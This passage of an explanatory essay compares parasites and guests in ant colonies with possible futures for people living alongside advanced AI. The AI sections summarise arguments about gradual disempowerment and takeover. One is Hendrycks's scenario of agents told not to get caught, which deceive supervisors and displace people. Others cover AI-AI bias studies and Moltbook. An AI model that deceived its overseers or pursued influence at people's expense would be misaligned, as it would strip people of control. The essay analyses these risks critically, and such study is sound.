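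Under the model, paper wasps that live with a parasitic wasp should become stricter because they meet more strangers. Instead, they accepted more strangers and also rejected more nestmates. A change of threshold can't explain both changes, because it reduces one kind of error as it increases the other. Scharf and colleagues suggest that the parasite interferes with recognition itself, which the model doesn't allow for.

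### Do ants fight harder against costly guests?

Von Beeren (2011), in *Social integration of macroparasites in ant societies*, tested whether ants are more aggressive towards guests that do more damage. He and his colleagues studied five species of rove beetle that live with two Malaysian army ants, *Leptogenys distinguenda* and *Leptogenys borneensis*. To estimate the damage each beetle could do, they starved it for a day and then shut it in a box with one ant larva for another day.

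They also put beetles in laboratory nests and recorded 50 consecutive encounters with workers. The aggression index is the number of aggressive encounters minus the number of peaceful ones, divided by the total. It runs from −1 (all peaceful) to 1 (all aggressive).

| Beetle | Host | Larvae that died | Median aggression index |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Maschwitzia ulrichi* | *L. distinguenda* | 120 of 125 | 0.20 |
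| *Witteia dentilabrum* | *L. distinguenda* | 21 of 26 | 0.28 |
| *Togpelenys gigantea* | *L. distinguenda* | 0 of 3 | −0.48 |
| *Parawroughtonilla hirsutus* | *L. borneensis* | 0 of 12 | −0.32 |
| *Leptogenonia roslii* | *L. borneensis* | 2 of 17 | −0.36 |

Two of the 28 larvae kept alone died in one host species, and none of the 24 died in the other. Workers attacked only the two beetles that killed larvae. These two mostly hid in the refuse outside the nest, and when the colony moved they usually followed after the last ants had gone. The other three lived among the workers and travelled with them.

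The pattern matches the researchers' prediction, but it rests on five species, and both killers live with the same host, *L. distinguenda*, which may simply be the more aggressive ant. The only evidence against this explanation is *T. gigantea*, a peaceful guest of the same host, and the researchers found just three of these beetles, all in one colony.

Scent could also explain the difference. According to unpublished data mentioned by von Beeren, the two peaceful guests of *L. borneensis* resemble their host chemically more than the two killers resemble theirs. The workers may therefore fail to detect the harmless beetles rather than tolerate them. This is compatible with von Beeren's argument that a guest that eats brood puts stronger pressure on its host to evolve a defence, so over many generations the host gets better at detecting that guest than a harmless one.

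This differs from Reeve's prediction. A worker can't see how much a beetle will harm the colony, and the simple threshold applies to every insect she meets. If brood-eating beetles became more common, she should become stricter towards harmless guests and even nestmates as well. Researchers could test this by adding brood-eating beetles to some colonies and then offering the same harmless guest to those colonies and to untreated ones.

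Ants also fail to fight off some harmful guests. In tests, for example, army ants left ant-hunting *Tetradonia* beetles alone. Von Beeren names the brood-eating butterfly caterpillars in *Myrmica* nests as an exception and suggests that they are ahead in the arms race. In the threshold model, too, most good mimics get in even when each one does a lot of harm.

### Why a secure nest might make parasites milder

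In *Social insect symbionts*, Hughes, Pierce and Boomsma (2008) describe the huge nests of some social insects as "homeostatic fortresses", where conditions stay stable and the inhabitants are safe from most outside dangers. They expect specialised parasites living in these nests to evolve to do less harm than the parasites of solitary insects or small colonies. They also expect mutualists to become less cooperative, and they expect both trends to help a nest accumulate many kinds of guest.

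The reasoning about parasites resembles a standard trade-off in models of disease. A parasite that takes more from its host can produce more offspring now, but it may kill the host sooner and lose its home. Let m be a colony's yearly death rate without the parasite and a the amount the parasite adds. Suppose the parasite's offspring reach new colonies at a rate proportional to the square root of a, so that each increase in harm brings a smaller gain. Its output over the colony's remaining life is then proportional to

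√a / (m + a)

This is greatest when a = m. If a colony would last 20 years on average without the parasite, the most successful parasite adds 0.05 to the colony's yearly death rate, compared with 0.5 for a colony that would last two years. The square root is an arbitrary choice, but with many other curves of diminishing gains, the most successful parasite is also milder in longer-lived hosts.

The argument assumes that a parasite's descendants stay in the colony long enough to benefit from its survival. Large blues leave the nest for good as adults, so they gain less from sparing the colony. Their host colonies are also small, so the heavy damage the caterpillars do fits the fortress account.

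Competition between parasites in the same nest is a more serious difficulty. If unrelated parasites share a colony, one that takes less leaves more for its rivals, and the colony may die just as soon. Von Beeren notes that theorists usually expect competition between strains of parasite to make them more harmful. Large nests should favour restraint, but they also house more kinds of guest, and competition among these guests undermines it.

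The two *Leptogenys* species give mixed support. *L. distinguenda* has larger colonies, with up to 50,000 workers, and at least 15 kinds of parasite, compared with three known from *L. borneensis*. This fits the prediction about diversity, although the researchers sampled three times as many *L. distinguenda* colonies for the beetle study. But the beetles that kill larvae live with *L. distinguenda*, which goes against the prediction about harm. Two host species are too few to settle either point. A proper test would compare the damage that related parasites do across many hosts with different colony sizes and lifespans.

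### Counting harm for the whole colony

A parasite can have very different effects on an ant and on her colony. Andersen, Ferrari and colleagues (2012), in *Disease Dynamics in a Specialized Parasite of Ant Societies*, point out that an infection that kills workers may be only a tolerable chronic disease for the colony. The tapeworm *Anomotaenia brevis* has the reverse effect, since infected workers live much longer but their nestmates are worse off.

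The tapeworm needs two hosts, an ant and a woodpecker. Workers of the small European ant *Temnothorax nylanderi* feed their larvae woodpecker droppings that contain the tapeworm's eggs. The young tapeworms live in the ant's abdomen until a woodpecker breaks open the stick or acorn where the colony nests and eats the ant, and they mature in the bird's gut. An infected worker is yellow instead of brown, does little work and is less likely to flee when something disturbs the nest.

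Beros, Lenhart and colleagues (2021), in *Extreme lifespan extension in tapeworm-infected ant workers*, followed 58 colonies for three years, 30 of them with infected workers. At the end, 52 of the 98 marked infected workers were still alive, while all the marked uninfected workers in the same colonies had died. Infected workers survived for an average of 842 days after marking, close to the queens' 862, while uninfected nurses averaged 296 and foragers 254. Irving (2026), in *A Wild Parasite Makes Ants Live Longer*, writes of lives "up to 10 times longer", but the study directly supports only a threefold difference. The true difference is larger, because over half the infected ants outlived the study, but nobody knows how much larger.

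The infected workers received more grooming, feeding and other care than the queen, without begging for it. Beros and colleagues put scent extracts on glass beads and found that workers touched beads that smelled of infected nestmates more often than beads that smelled of healthy ones. Scent may therefore attract the extra care, but the experiment doesn't show that the care lengthens the ants' lives. The infection also changes the ants' bodies directly. Mainz University's *Tapeworm makes ants live longer* reports that the tissue that stores fat and runs much of their metabolism becomes more like a queen's.

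These workers' longer lives bring the colony little benefit, because a worker contributes mainly through her work and they do very little. Foragers died at a rate about 44% higher in colonies with infected workers than in uninfected colonies. Extra work is a plausible cause, although Beros and colleagues found no sign of physical strain in the healthy workers' metabolism, weight or fat reserves. Similarly, Beani, Dallai and colleagues (2021), in *A Strepsipteran parasite extends the lifespan of workers in a social wasp*, found that two-thirds of paper wasp workers carrying a female of one parasitic insect survived the winter, as future queens do, though infected wasps do no work for the colony.

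It is less clear whether the ant colony as a whole loses offspring. In *Ant societies buffer individual-level effects of parasite infections*, Scharf, Modlmeier and colleagues (2012) studied a heavily infected population and found that colonies with the tapeworm produced as much per worker as those without. The infected colonies produced a higher proportion of males, though, which may be a sign of stress. The 2021 study likewise found no difference in queen survival between infected and uninfected colonies.

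Those comparisons treat a colony with one infected worker the same as a colony where most are infected. Sistermans, Darras and colleagues (2025), in *Parasite prevalence in a social host has colony-wide impacts on transcriptional activity*, reanalysed the three-year data using the share of workers infected. For each additional percentage point, the queen's death rate rose by about 9% (95% confidence interval 4% to 14%). Each of these colonies has only one queen, so her death is a large loss. The result is a correlation, however, and a colony already in decline could end up with a high infected share just because healthy workers die first.

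In an earlier experiment that BioMed Central describes, Beros and her colleagues found that adding infected workers also made a colony less aggressive towards outsiders of its own species, but not towards those of a different species. The researchers suggest that infected ants make scents in the nest more varied, and the threshold model predicts that more varied scents would have this effect. If the standard deviation of members' scents in the first example rises from 0.05 to 0.07, the best threshold rises from 0.215 to 0.244 and the share of outsiders admitted rises from 20% to 29%. Ants of another species probably smell too different for such a small change to get them admitted.

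The tapeworm may harm the colony in at least three ways that examining only infected ants would miss: nestmates die early, the queen is at greater risk, and the colony is less able to defend itself against other colonies. The cost of admission in Reeve's equation has to include all such effects on the colony's reproduction.

### Keeping a partner worth tending

An aphid or caterpillar that ants tend uses energy to make sugary food for them, so one that provides less but still gets protection should leave more offspring. Over time, such cheats could replace the partners that provide more, and tending would no longer benefit the colony.

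Biologists have proposed two ways ants could prevent this. In partner choice, ants spend their time on the partners that give most and neglect the rest. With sanctions, they go further and reduce what a poor partner gets, for instance by eating aphids that secrete little honeydew. Neither requires ants to understand cheating, since a worker exercises partner choice just by leaving a plant with no food for a better one.

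Both work if providing food makes enough difference to how the ants treat the partner. Let k be the cost of providing it, B the value of protection, q₁ the chance that ants protect a generous partner and q₀ the chance that they protect a cheat. Being generous pays if

(q₁ − q₀) × B > k

Suppose protection by ants increases an aphid's number of offspring by half, and providing honeydew reduces it by a tenth. An aphid that provides honeydew will then have more offspring than one that doesn't if doing so raises its chance of protection by more than 20 percentage points. If ants protected every aphid on a plant equally, an aphid that provided no honeydew would have more offspring than those that did, however much protection helped.

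This gives one possible reason for Hughes and colleagues' prediction that mutualists in large, secure nests become less cooperative. A partner inside such a nest gets shelter even if it provides nothing, so q₀ is high and the difference is small. Leaf-cutting ants seem to be an exception, because their colonies are among the largest of any ants, yet their fungi still feed them well. The fungus depends on young queens to carry it to new nests. This shared interest, which biologists call partner fidelity, can maintain cooperation without choice or punishment.

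Partner choice assumes that ants can tell good partners from bad ones and have other partners available. Ants can learn the scent of caterpillars that feed them, which is some evidence for the first assumption, but secretions that alter the ants' brain chemistry might interfere with the choice. Aphids living side by side are often clones of one mother, so ants could favour a generous family without telling its members apart, as long as different families live on different shoots.

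No one has tested the assumption that the ants' choices affect how their partners evolve. Ants that eat poor producers may simply be taking meat where honeydew is scarce, and later generations of aphids might produce no more of it as a result. To test the assumption, researchers could keep groups of several aphid families for many generations, letting ants choose among the families in some groups and reach only one family at a time in others. If choice maintains cooperation, families that provide more honeydew should become more common only where the ants can choose.

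## Arguments that compare people with the outsiders in an ant nest

Several writers have asked what would happen to people living among machines more capable than they are. Their answers cover much the same range as the fates of outsiders in an ant nest, though only some of the writers mention ants.

### Butler's horses, dogs and aphid

In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines", signed "Cellarius". His *Canterbury Pieces* (1914) reprints it. Butler had recently read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and applied its ideas to machinery. He predicted that machines would overtake people and then keep them as people keep horses and dogs. He wrote that people would probably be better off, because the machines would depend on them for fuel, repairs and the building of new machines.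 That dependence might end if machines learned to reproduce by themselves, which he said people were doing their best to bring about.

Much of the letter is a joke. Butler claims that eating meat has made farm animals happier on the whole, and he imagines people longing for two steam engines to have young. He ends by demanding the destruction of every machine and says that if this is impossible, people are already slaves. Two years later he sent the same newspaper an article that begins with a late-night glass of whisky and calls his earlier view a mistake.

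The aphid comes from Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). Its narrator visits a country that has destroyed its advanced machines, and he translates the treatise that led it to do so. The treatise's fictional author says that a human body is full of tiny organisms and may be only "another kind of ant-heap". He then asks whether man might become a parasite on the machines, "an affectionate machine-tickling aphid".

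The ant heap in Butler's passage is the human body, not a society of machines. Real ants stroke aphids to get honeydew, but in Butler's image the aphid does the tickling. "Parasite" also fits an aphid's relationship with the plant it feeds on better than its relationship with ants. The phrase is therefore a passing joke about dependence, and Butler doesn't suggest that machines would tend people for something people produce.

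He does suggest this in the next chapter, but again with horses and dogs. The treatise describes people who expect to be comfortable under the machines and see no need to worry about man's happiness "so long as he continues to be in any way profitable to the machines". Its author rejects their view, mainly because the thought of being surpassed would destroy his self-respect. His side wins, and the country bans everything invented in the previous 271 years.

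Some reviewers thought Butler was making fun of Darwin. In a preface dated June 1872, he denied it and said his real target was another book, which he did not name. He called his chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". Reading either the letter or the novel as a sincere forecast would therefore be a mistake.

The condition about profit still deserves attention because roughly the same condition protects an aphid from ants. In Offenberg's study, ants ate many more of their aphids once they had honey.

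### Would AI systems trade with people?

The best argument that people could become tended partners comes from Grace's (2023) essay *We don't trade with ants*. The essay criticises a common reply to the suggestion that advanced AI might trade with people, which is that people don't trade with ants. Grace agrees that they don't, but disputes the usual explanation that ants have nothing people want that people couldn't simply take.

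Ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or chasing pests off crops, and nobody can force them to do it. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar, and she rounds their pay up to $5 a day. Meat ants can strip a small carcass at about 70 grams a day, so she reckons a colony could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria for that price. Human cleaners in the United States cost about $35 an hour.

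Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't tell the ants what they want or what they would pay. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise. If people could offer ants a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, both sides would gain. People and AI systems can communicate, so this barrier doesn't exist between them. Grace doubts that an AI system would need to share all its concepts with people to make a deal. The honey offer, for example, would need very few shared concepts.

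This is a good reply to people who use ants to argue that trade is impossible, but it doesn't show that trade would last. Aphids give ants food in exchange for protection without any agreement. Leaf-cutters, which are on Grace's own list of useful ants, stop collecting leaves that poison their fungus, apparently because the fungus gives off a chemical signal. A tended partner doesn't need to converse as long as it supplies something that the other side can't get more easily elsewhere.

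Grace expects that people will eventually become less useful to AI systems than ants could be to people, but argues that this might happen long after the systems become powerful. She adds that even a creature with no skills can offer to move out of the way. This is a poor bargain, because a creature that moves to avoid being killed is still worse off than one left alone.

Useful skills would also not be enough if living became too expensive. Suppose a person's work is worth $50 a day to firms run by AI systems, and the land, food and energy the person needs cost $30. Both sides gain. But if the firms could earn $200 a day from the same land and energy, they could outbid the person for them, and $50 would no longer be enough to live on, even though the person could still work and negotiate as well as before. Someone who owned the land would be safe, because they would receive the higher rent.

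### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe competition for land and energy as one danger. They give two reasons why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The institutions also need people to do the work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and a government that taxes this income has a reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. A government also has to avoid giving orders that its soldiers and officials would refuse.

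If AI systems did most of the work, this second source of influence would weaken. This could happen without any AI system seizing power. Each company or government might hand tasks to AI systems because its competitors had done so, even if everyone would prefer that people kept more influence.

The best evidence for the argument comes from rentier states, which depend largely on revenue from oil or other resources. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing most citizens, and they tend to respond less to what citizens want. The comparison is imperfect, since these states still need people to guard and run them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of income. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still depends on its citizens' work.

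Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder case, people stay prosperous because they own capital or receive money from the state, but they have less and less influence over the economy. In the extreme case, people can't afford necessities, or can no longer get them because suppliers earn more by serving AI systems. They compare these people with cattle on an industrial farm, which live on food and shelter from systems they neither understand nor influence.

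The milder case most resembles that of a guest in an ant nest, such as a silverfish, that does too little harm to be worth keeping out. But people need far more land and energy than a silverfish takes from a nest, so they would have little security if they were tolerated only because they did little harm.

Legal rights might protect people better, and they work a little like a colony's scent. Worker ants accept a guest with the right scent without checking whether it does any work, much as election officials let eligible people vote without checking whether they are productive. But people with legal rights aren't deceiving anyone, so "tolerated dependant" describes them better than "tolerated mimic". Their protection lasts only as long as institutions keep checking legal status rather than productivity.

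*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while people still did essential work, institutions would still need them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds another condition: people lose influence if they come to depend on AI systems and have no practical way to contest or replace them. That resembles entrenchment in parasitic ants. People could also check for this condition, for instance by finding out whether a hospital can still treat patients with its AI systems switched off.

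### Selection among AI systems

AI systems that compete well could also spread and displace people. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection applies to AI because systems vary, pass on their features to later versions and differ in how widely people adopt or copy them. He expects the most successful systems to be selfish, meaning that they increase their own influence at people's expense.

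To show how this could happen, he imagines companies giving AI agents different limits. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it makes more money and rivals copy it. Supervisors check less often as months or years pass without an obvious mistake. Eventually AI systems help design their successors, and people have less say in what the new systems are like.

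A simple model of selection shows how even a small advantage could matter. Suppose that companies repeatedly choose which agents to keep and copy. Then

odds after n rounds = starting odds × (1 + s)ⁿ

where the odds are the number of loosely limited agents divided by the number of strictly limited ones, and s is the advantage of the loosely limited ones in each round. If they start as 1% of all agents and have a 2% advantage, they become the majority after about 232 rounds. If fines and lost customers turn that advantage into a 2% disadvantage, after the same number of rounds they make up only about one agent in 10,000.

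The prediction therefore depends on whether courts, customers and regulators catch enough violations to make s negative. Butler's 1863 letter already contains the objection that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. Farmers have bred docile cattle by selecting for usefulness. Hendrycks would reply that buyers can select only for what they can see. An agent that deceives its supervisors may look more useful than an honest one, so buyers could end up selecting for deception.

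In this scenario, AI systems would displace people by taking over their work, resources and influence. "Prey" is a misleading word for people here, since the systems gain nothing by consuming them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's argument, points out that a system could selfishly displace people without malice, and without even knowing what a human is. Such a system would differ from a worker ant that detects an intruder and attacks it.

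Hendrycks mentions ants as an example of cooperation produced by evolution, but he argues that the development of AI lacks the conditions for it. Even if he is wrong, cooperation among AI systems would not necessarily help people. Army ants, for example, hunt more effectively because they cooperate closely with their nestmates.

Kulveit and colleagues supply a premise about why institutions look after people, and Hendrycks supplies one about which AI systems spread, but neither source bases its case on the guests of ants. Grace writes about people and ants to show that the comparison misleads.

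### One organism instead of two

In his 1865 article, Butler suggests that people and machines may not be separate parties. He describes machines as extra limbs that people have added to their bodies. A spade, for example, lengthens the arm, and a notebook extends the memory. In *Erewhon*, the only serious opponent of the anti-machine treatise holds the same view. If this view is right, machines are parts of people, and it makes little sense to ask whether they will keep people as guests.

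Two partners come closest to being one evolutionary unit when they reproduce together, because neither can then leave more descendants by harming the other. Leaf-cutting ants and their fungus reproduce together, but people and AI systems don't. A company can make a million copies of a system whether or not the system's users have children, and it can replace the system without replacing the users.

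A possible answer comes from the anti-machine treatise, whose fictional author argues that people are already part of the machines' reproductive system, as the bumblebee is part of the red clover's. But helping another species to reproduce creates dependence without merging the two. Bees and clover are still separate species, and their interests can conflict. For example, a plant that attracted bees without making nectar would save energy but leave the bees unfed.

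Even a true merger might not preserve people as they are now. The writer who calls machines limbs worries that they will make life too easy and that the human body will become "purely rudimentary". Workerless parasitic ants have similarly lost genes.

### How far the differences protect people

The most obvious difference between people and the guests of ants is that people design, train and own AI systems, whereas guests such as silverfish do not build the colonies they live in. This mainly weakens the case for displacement, because an owner can retrain a harmful system or switch it off. It also eases the problem of rising costs, since owners would receive the profits.

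But many people own little or nothing of these systems, and those who do may find it too costly to use their control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that insist on close human oversight could lose business to those that don't. Ownership also depends on courts and police to enforce it. Making or rearing something doesn't guarantee control over it. *Myrmica* workers raise large blue caterpillars that eat the ants' brood, and in that comparison people are the host ants and AI is the guest.

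AI systems also learn from a lot of human writing, so they pick up human concepts and much of what people say they value. Ants and silverfish have no comparable shared culture. This difference weakens the case for displacement and supports Grace's view that bargaining would be possible. But a system can learn to predict what people value without being guided by it, much as *Malayatelura* silverfish pick up their hosts' scent and still steal their food.

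The share of human writing in the training data may also fall, and text made by AI systems can shape later ones. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this material entered the data for later systems. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting, though the harm was small.

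A more direct objection to Hendrycks's argument is that designers don't have to wait for selection. An ant population may need many generations to evolve resistance to a parasite, but a developer that finds a fault can change the next version. Selection can only favour traits that already occur, while designers can also add new ones.

Hendrycks answers that some developers will make their systems safer and others won't, and that buyers will choose between them. Deliberate design changes which systems are available, but competition still affects which ones spread. Fast redesign could speed up selection by producing more versions to choose from. His answer is weaker if the same safety rules bind every developer, because a company gains less by leaving a safeguard out. It is also weaker if safer systems are more reliable and customers prefer them for that reason.

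Unlike aphids, people can make rules that tax the profits of AI, reserve certain decisions for humans and give everyone a share of the income. This is the best objection to the idea that people must become powerless dependants, because they could make these rules while institutions still need people.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that a law protects people only if someone enforces it, and that AI could take over enforcement too. Solving one problem by law could also create another. If most citizens lived on state payments, the state would have more power over them and less need of their taxes. Companies that profit from AI could also spend some of their profits on lobbying against limits.

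Legislation can still be useful, but this suggests that its timing matters and that laws should preserve people's ability to enforce them later. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money the systems spend without supervision. A steady rise would give some warning while people could still respond. The researchers also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

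### Could people rely on an AI that cared about them?

Nothing suggests that ants care what happens to their guests, whereas developers might be able to make AI systems that care about people. Such a system could look after people who produced nothing for it, while a colony has no reason to look after an aphid that gives it nothing. This possibility weakens both the case for displacement and the claim that people are safe only while they are useful.

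Hendrycks replies that a caring system might lose out to less scrupulous ones. Another reply is that kind treatment can leave people with little control. A well-kept dog, for example, comes from a thriving lineage and may live well, but its owner decides where it goes and whether it breeds. Researchers can test which outcomes today's AI systems prefer, but the results are only indirect evidence about much more capable systems.

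In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer reverses the usual roles and asks how ants could get humans to serve them. The ants stand for people and the humans for superintelligent AI. He assumes that the humans reliably do what the ants want, as the ants themselves would understand it, and explores what could still go wrong in seven short fictional memoirs.

In the first case, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. These humans have never studied disease, so they can only watch when colonies begin to die. In the second case, the humans are free to act as they like and get great satisfaction from killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside ant colonies in order to kill them, and sometimes an anteater eats many ants before the humans kill it. The ants can't object, because they have no concept of a farm.

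Tighter limits prevent this but make the humans less useful. If they may only give information, they can tell the ants where food is but can't explain an infection. If they may take only actions that ants would recognise, they can lead a sick ant away from the nest but can't use an antifungal drug. In the last memoir, the humans try to work out what the ants would want if the ants understood as much as humans do. A council decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, although its members disagree and no ant can confirm it.

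Conitzer acknowledges that the analogy is "very much broken" in one respect, because people create AI. He says this doesn't affect his question, which is what success would look like and not how to achieve it. He finds none of the arrangements he imagines fully satisfactory. He adds that many researchers may be thinking of less powerful AI, such as systems that are much faster than people but don't understand the world much better, and that their methods could work for those systems.

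The memoirs also depend on the ants being unable to learn what a disease is. People can learn, ask questions and build on earlier discoveries, so they might understand much of what a superintelligent system proposed if it explained its plans patiently. Conitzer considers this possibility but sees no reason to be confident that people could understand everything important. He points out that people still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century.

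Most of his ants are not obviously worse off than ants without human helpers. They lose many colonies to disease, but presumably would have anyway. He says that only the anteater farms are worse for the ants than having no humans around. The memoirs are therefore stronger evidence that people might miss out on much of what a caring AI could do for them than that such an AI would harm them.

Grace and Conitzer reach different conclusions partly because they consider different tasks. Two parties to a bargain need to agree only on the exchange, such as honey in return for leaving the house. An AI system that looked after people's interests in general would need to know what they want in situations they have never imagined. People might therefore be able to trade with a system long after they could no longer judge whether it was looking after them well.

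## Observations of how AI agents treat people and one another

Grace and Conitzer both write about AI systems that do not exist yet, and studies of current systems can test only small parts of the comparison. AI agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks through other software. They still follow people's instructions and run on computers that people own and maintain, so no system studied so far is a colony with people as outsiders. Researchers can still study whether AI models favour their own kind, whether people can pass as agents, and whether agents pay people for work.

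### Do models favour AI-written text?

The style of a written offer may be the nearest equivalent of an insect's scent. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested whether style affects the choices of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The team included Jan Kulveit, lead author on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then wrote their own versions. For products, the models received a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description. For papers they received the full text without its abstract, and for films only the title and year. The researchers then showed each model a human and an AI description of the same item and asked it to recommend one.

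Thirteen research assistants made similar choices, without knowing which descriptions came from a model. They judged only the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Item | Writer of the AI text | People chose the AI text | Models chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
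| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The human choices matter because if the AI descriptions were simply better, people should have preferred them too, and for products they clearly didn't. But only six people judged each kind of item, and Laurito and colleagues call this part of the study preliminary. People could also say they had no preference, while the models were prompted to choose. The film results are the hardest to interpret, because a model given only the title and year may have described the plot differently.

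Some models also tended to pick whichever description came first, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders. This tendency can hide a preference for AI text. If a model picks the first item regardless of content 80% of the time and picks the AI text in 90% of the remaining cases, it picks the AI text only 58% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9).

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the same choices to separate a model's preference for its own text from a preference for AI text in general. Models chose their own product descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time, and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time. Across products, papers and films, the advantage for a model's own text averaged 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). Of the 120 possible ways to match the five models as judges with the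 five as writers, 17 gave an advantage at least as large, so chance could easily explain the 1.9-point advantage.

An advantage of five points would almost certainly have shown up in the data, but one of two or three could have gone undetected. By contrast, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest, but the counts are public and anyone can repeat the calculation. The calculation is not a new replication, and all five models date from 2024 or earlier.

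Żatuchin also reviews newer studies, most of which test whether models that grade answers favour their own. The results vary. Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of equally good answers. Eight favoured their own and nine favoured the other. Awuni and colleagues (2026) found that models gave an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points to other models from the same family.

The family advantage may reflect a preference for familiar text rather than for relatives, since related models probably learn similar habits from similar data. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) found that models gave higher scores to text they could predict easily, whoever wrote it. Davidson and colleagues (2024) and Bai and colleagues (2025) found that models could not consistently recognise their own text.

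Preferring a style is much weaker than recognizing a member of one's own group. Laurito and colleagues didn't ask the models who had written the descriptions. A person could probably get the same advantage by having a model rewrite an advertisement, much as some guests of ant colonies acquire their hosts' scent. Laurito and colleagues expect people who can't or won't pay for AI writing to lose out. If so, the preference would at first divide people by their access to AI. It would shut people out more generally only if companies kept the best models for their own agents, which the researchers consider more speculative.

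To test whether models recognise a fellow member, an experimenter could vary a text's style and its stated author separately. Models that favoured an AI author even when the prose looked human would be responding to membership, or at least to a claim of it. Chae and colleagues (2026), also in Żatuchin's review, found that merely labelling an answer as a model's own changed the score the model gave it. This is some evidence that labels matter, but it concerns a model's own work, not AI in general.

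### People and agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents only, opened in late January 2026. Accounts there wrote about their own consciousness, founded a religion based on crustaceans and published manifestos against humanity. Many commentators took these posts as signs of independent machine behaviour.

People were heavily involved in the site. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites the security company Wiz, which found that the site's database was unprotected and that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. The news site 404 Media found that the same fault let people post as any agent. An impostor therefore needed only an agent's access key, regardless of what the impostor wrote.

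A person can also direct an agent without impersonating it. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which an operator specifies an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some operators give the agent a lot of freedom and others give it very little. The study also found that people bypassed the site's agent check to post large amounts of spam.

Li tried to tell the two kinds of activity apart by their timing. The software behind the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can tell an agent to post at any moment. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the time between posts:

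CoV = s / m

Here m is the average gap and s is the standard deviation of the gaps. Li classed accounts with a value below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and 29.9% fell in between. The remaining 82% of all accounts had posted too little to classify.

These percentages are much less certain than they look, because Li had no accounts of known origin to check the method against. An agent also decides whether to post each time it wakes. If it posts at random a quarter of the times it wakes, its CoV is √(1 − 0.25), or about 0.87, which puts it in the uncertain group. It would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes to count as autonomous.

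A site outage could distort the result further. Suppose an agent posts every four hours, except that one of its 20 gaps between posts lasts 44 hours because the site is down. Its CoV would be about 1.5, so it would count as human-influenced unless the calculation left out that gap.

A person can write a script that posts at regular times, so an account could also be wrongly classed as autonomous. The accounts that Li classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but an agent that wakes every four hours visits only six times. Some of them were probably running on a different schedule or posting several times per visit. Regular timing is good evidence of automation, but an automated account may still be following a person's detailed instructions.

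Li tested the method mainly against a shutdown at the end of January, after which operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, and Li concludes that human-influenced accounts returned first. But elsewhere Li attributes a high share of autonomous accounts in the first three days to their resuming before people did. These explanations conflict, so the shutdown gives the method little support. Wiz's finding and the operators' files are better evidence of human involvement, though neither shows what share of posts people wrote or ordered.

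The hostile posts are weak evidence about how agents would treat people. They fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards, which Li attributes to operators who didn't return. Fading novelty could also explain the drop, and the account that first posted such material had ambiguous timing. The friendlier habit of calling an agent's owner "my human" has a simpler explanation, since the site's instructions suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

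It is also unclear whether agents treated posts by people differently. Threads started by accounts with irregular timing received an average of 24 comments, compared with 15 for those with regular timing. But the irregular accounts' opening posts were longer, and four coordinated accounts wrote about a third of all the comments collected in the first ten days or so. A normal reply also wouldn't show that an agent had mistaken a person for another agent, because it might have detected the person and replied anyway, just as ants may detect a guest and ignore it. Researchers could separate these possibilities by having people and agents post through identical accounts, then comparing the replies with the agents' guesses about who wrote each post.

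Moltbook was not much of a collective either. When one account commented on another's post, the other returned the comment only about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in human social networks. The true figure is probably higher, because Li collected complete threads for only 11.6% of comments. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found that a small group of accounts dominated claims about identity on the site, but it did not check that the accounts were non-human or compare them with a human forum, where discussion of AI might show the same concentration.

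### Agents that hire people

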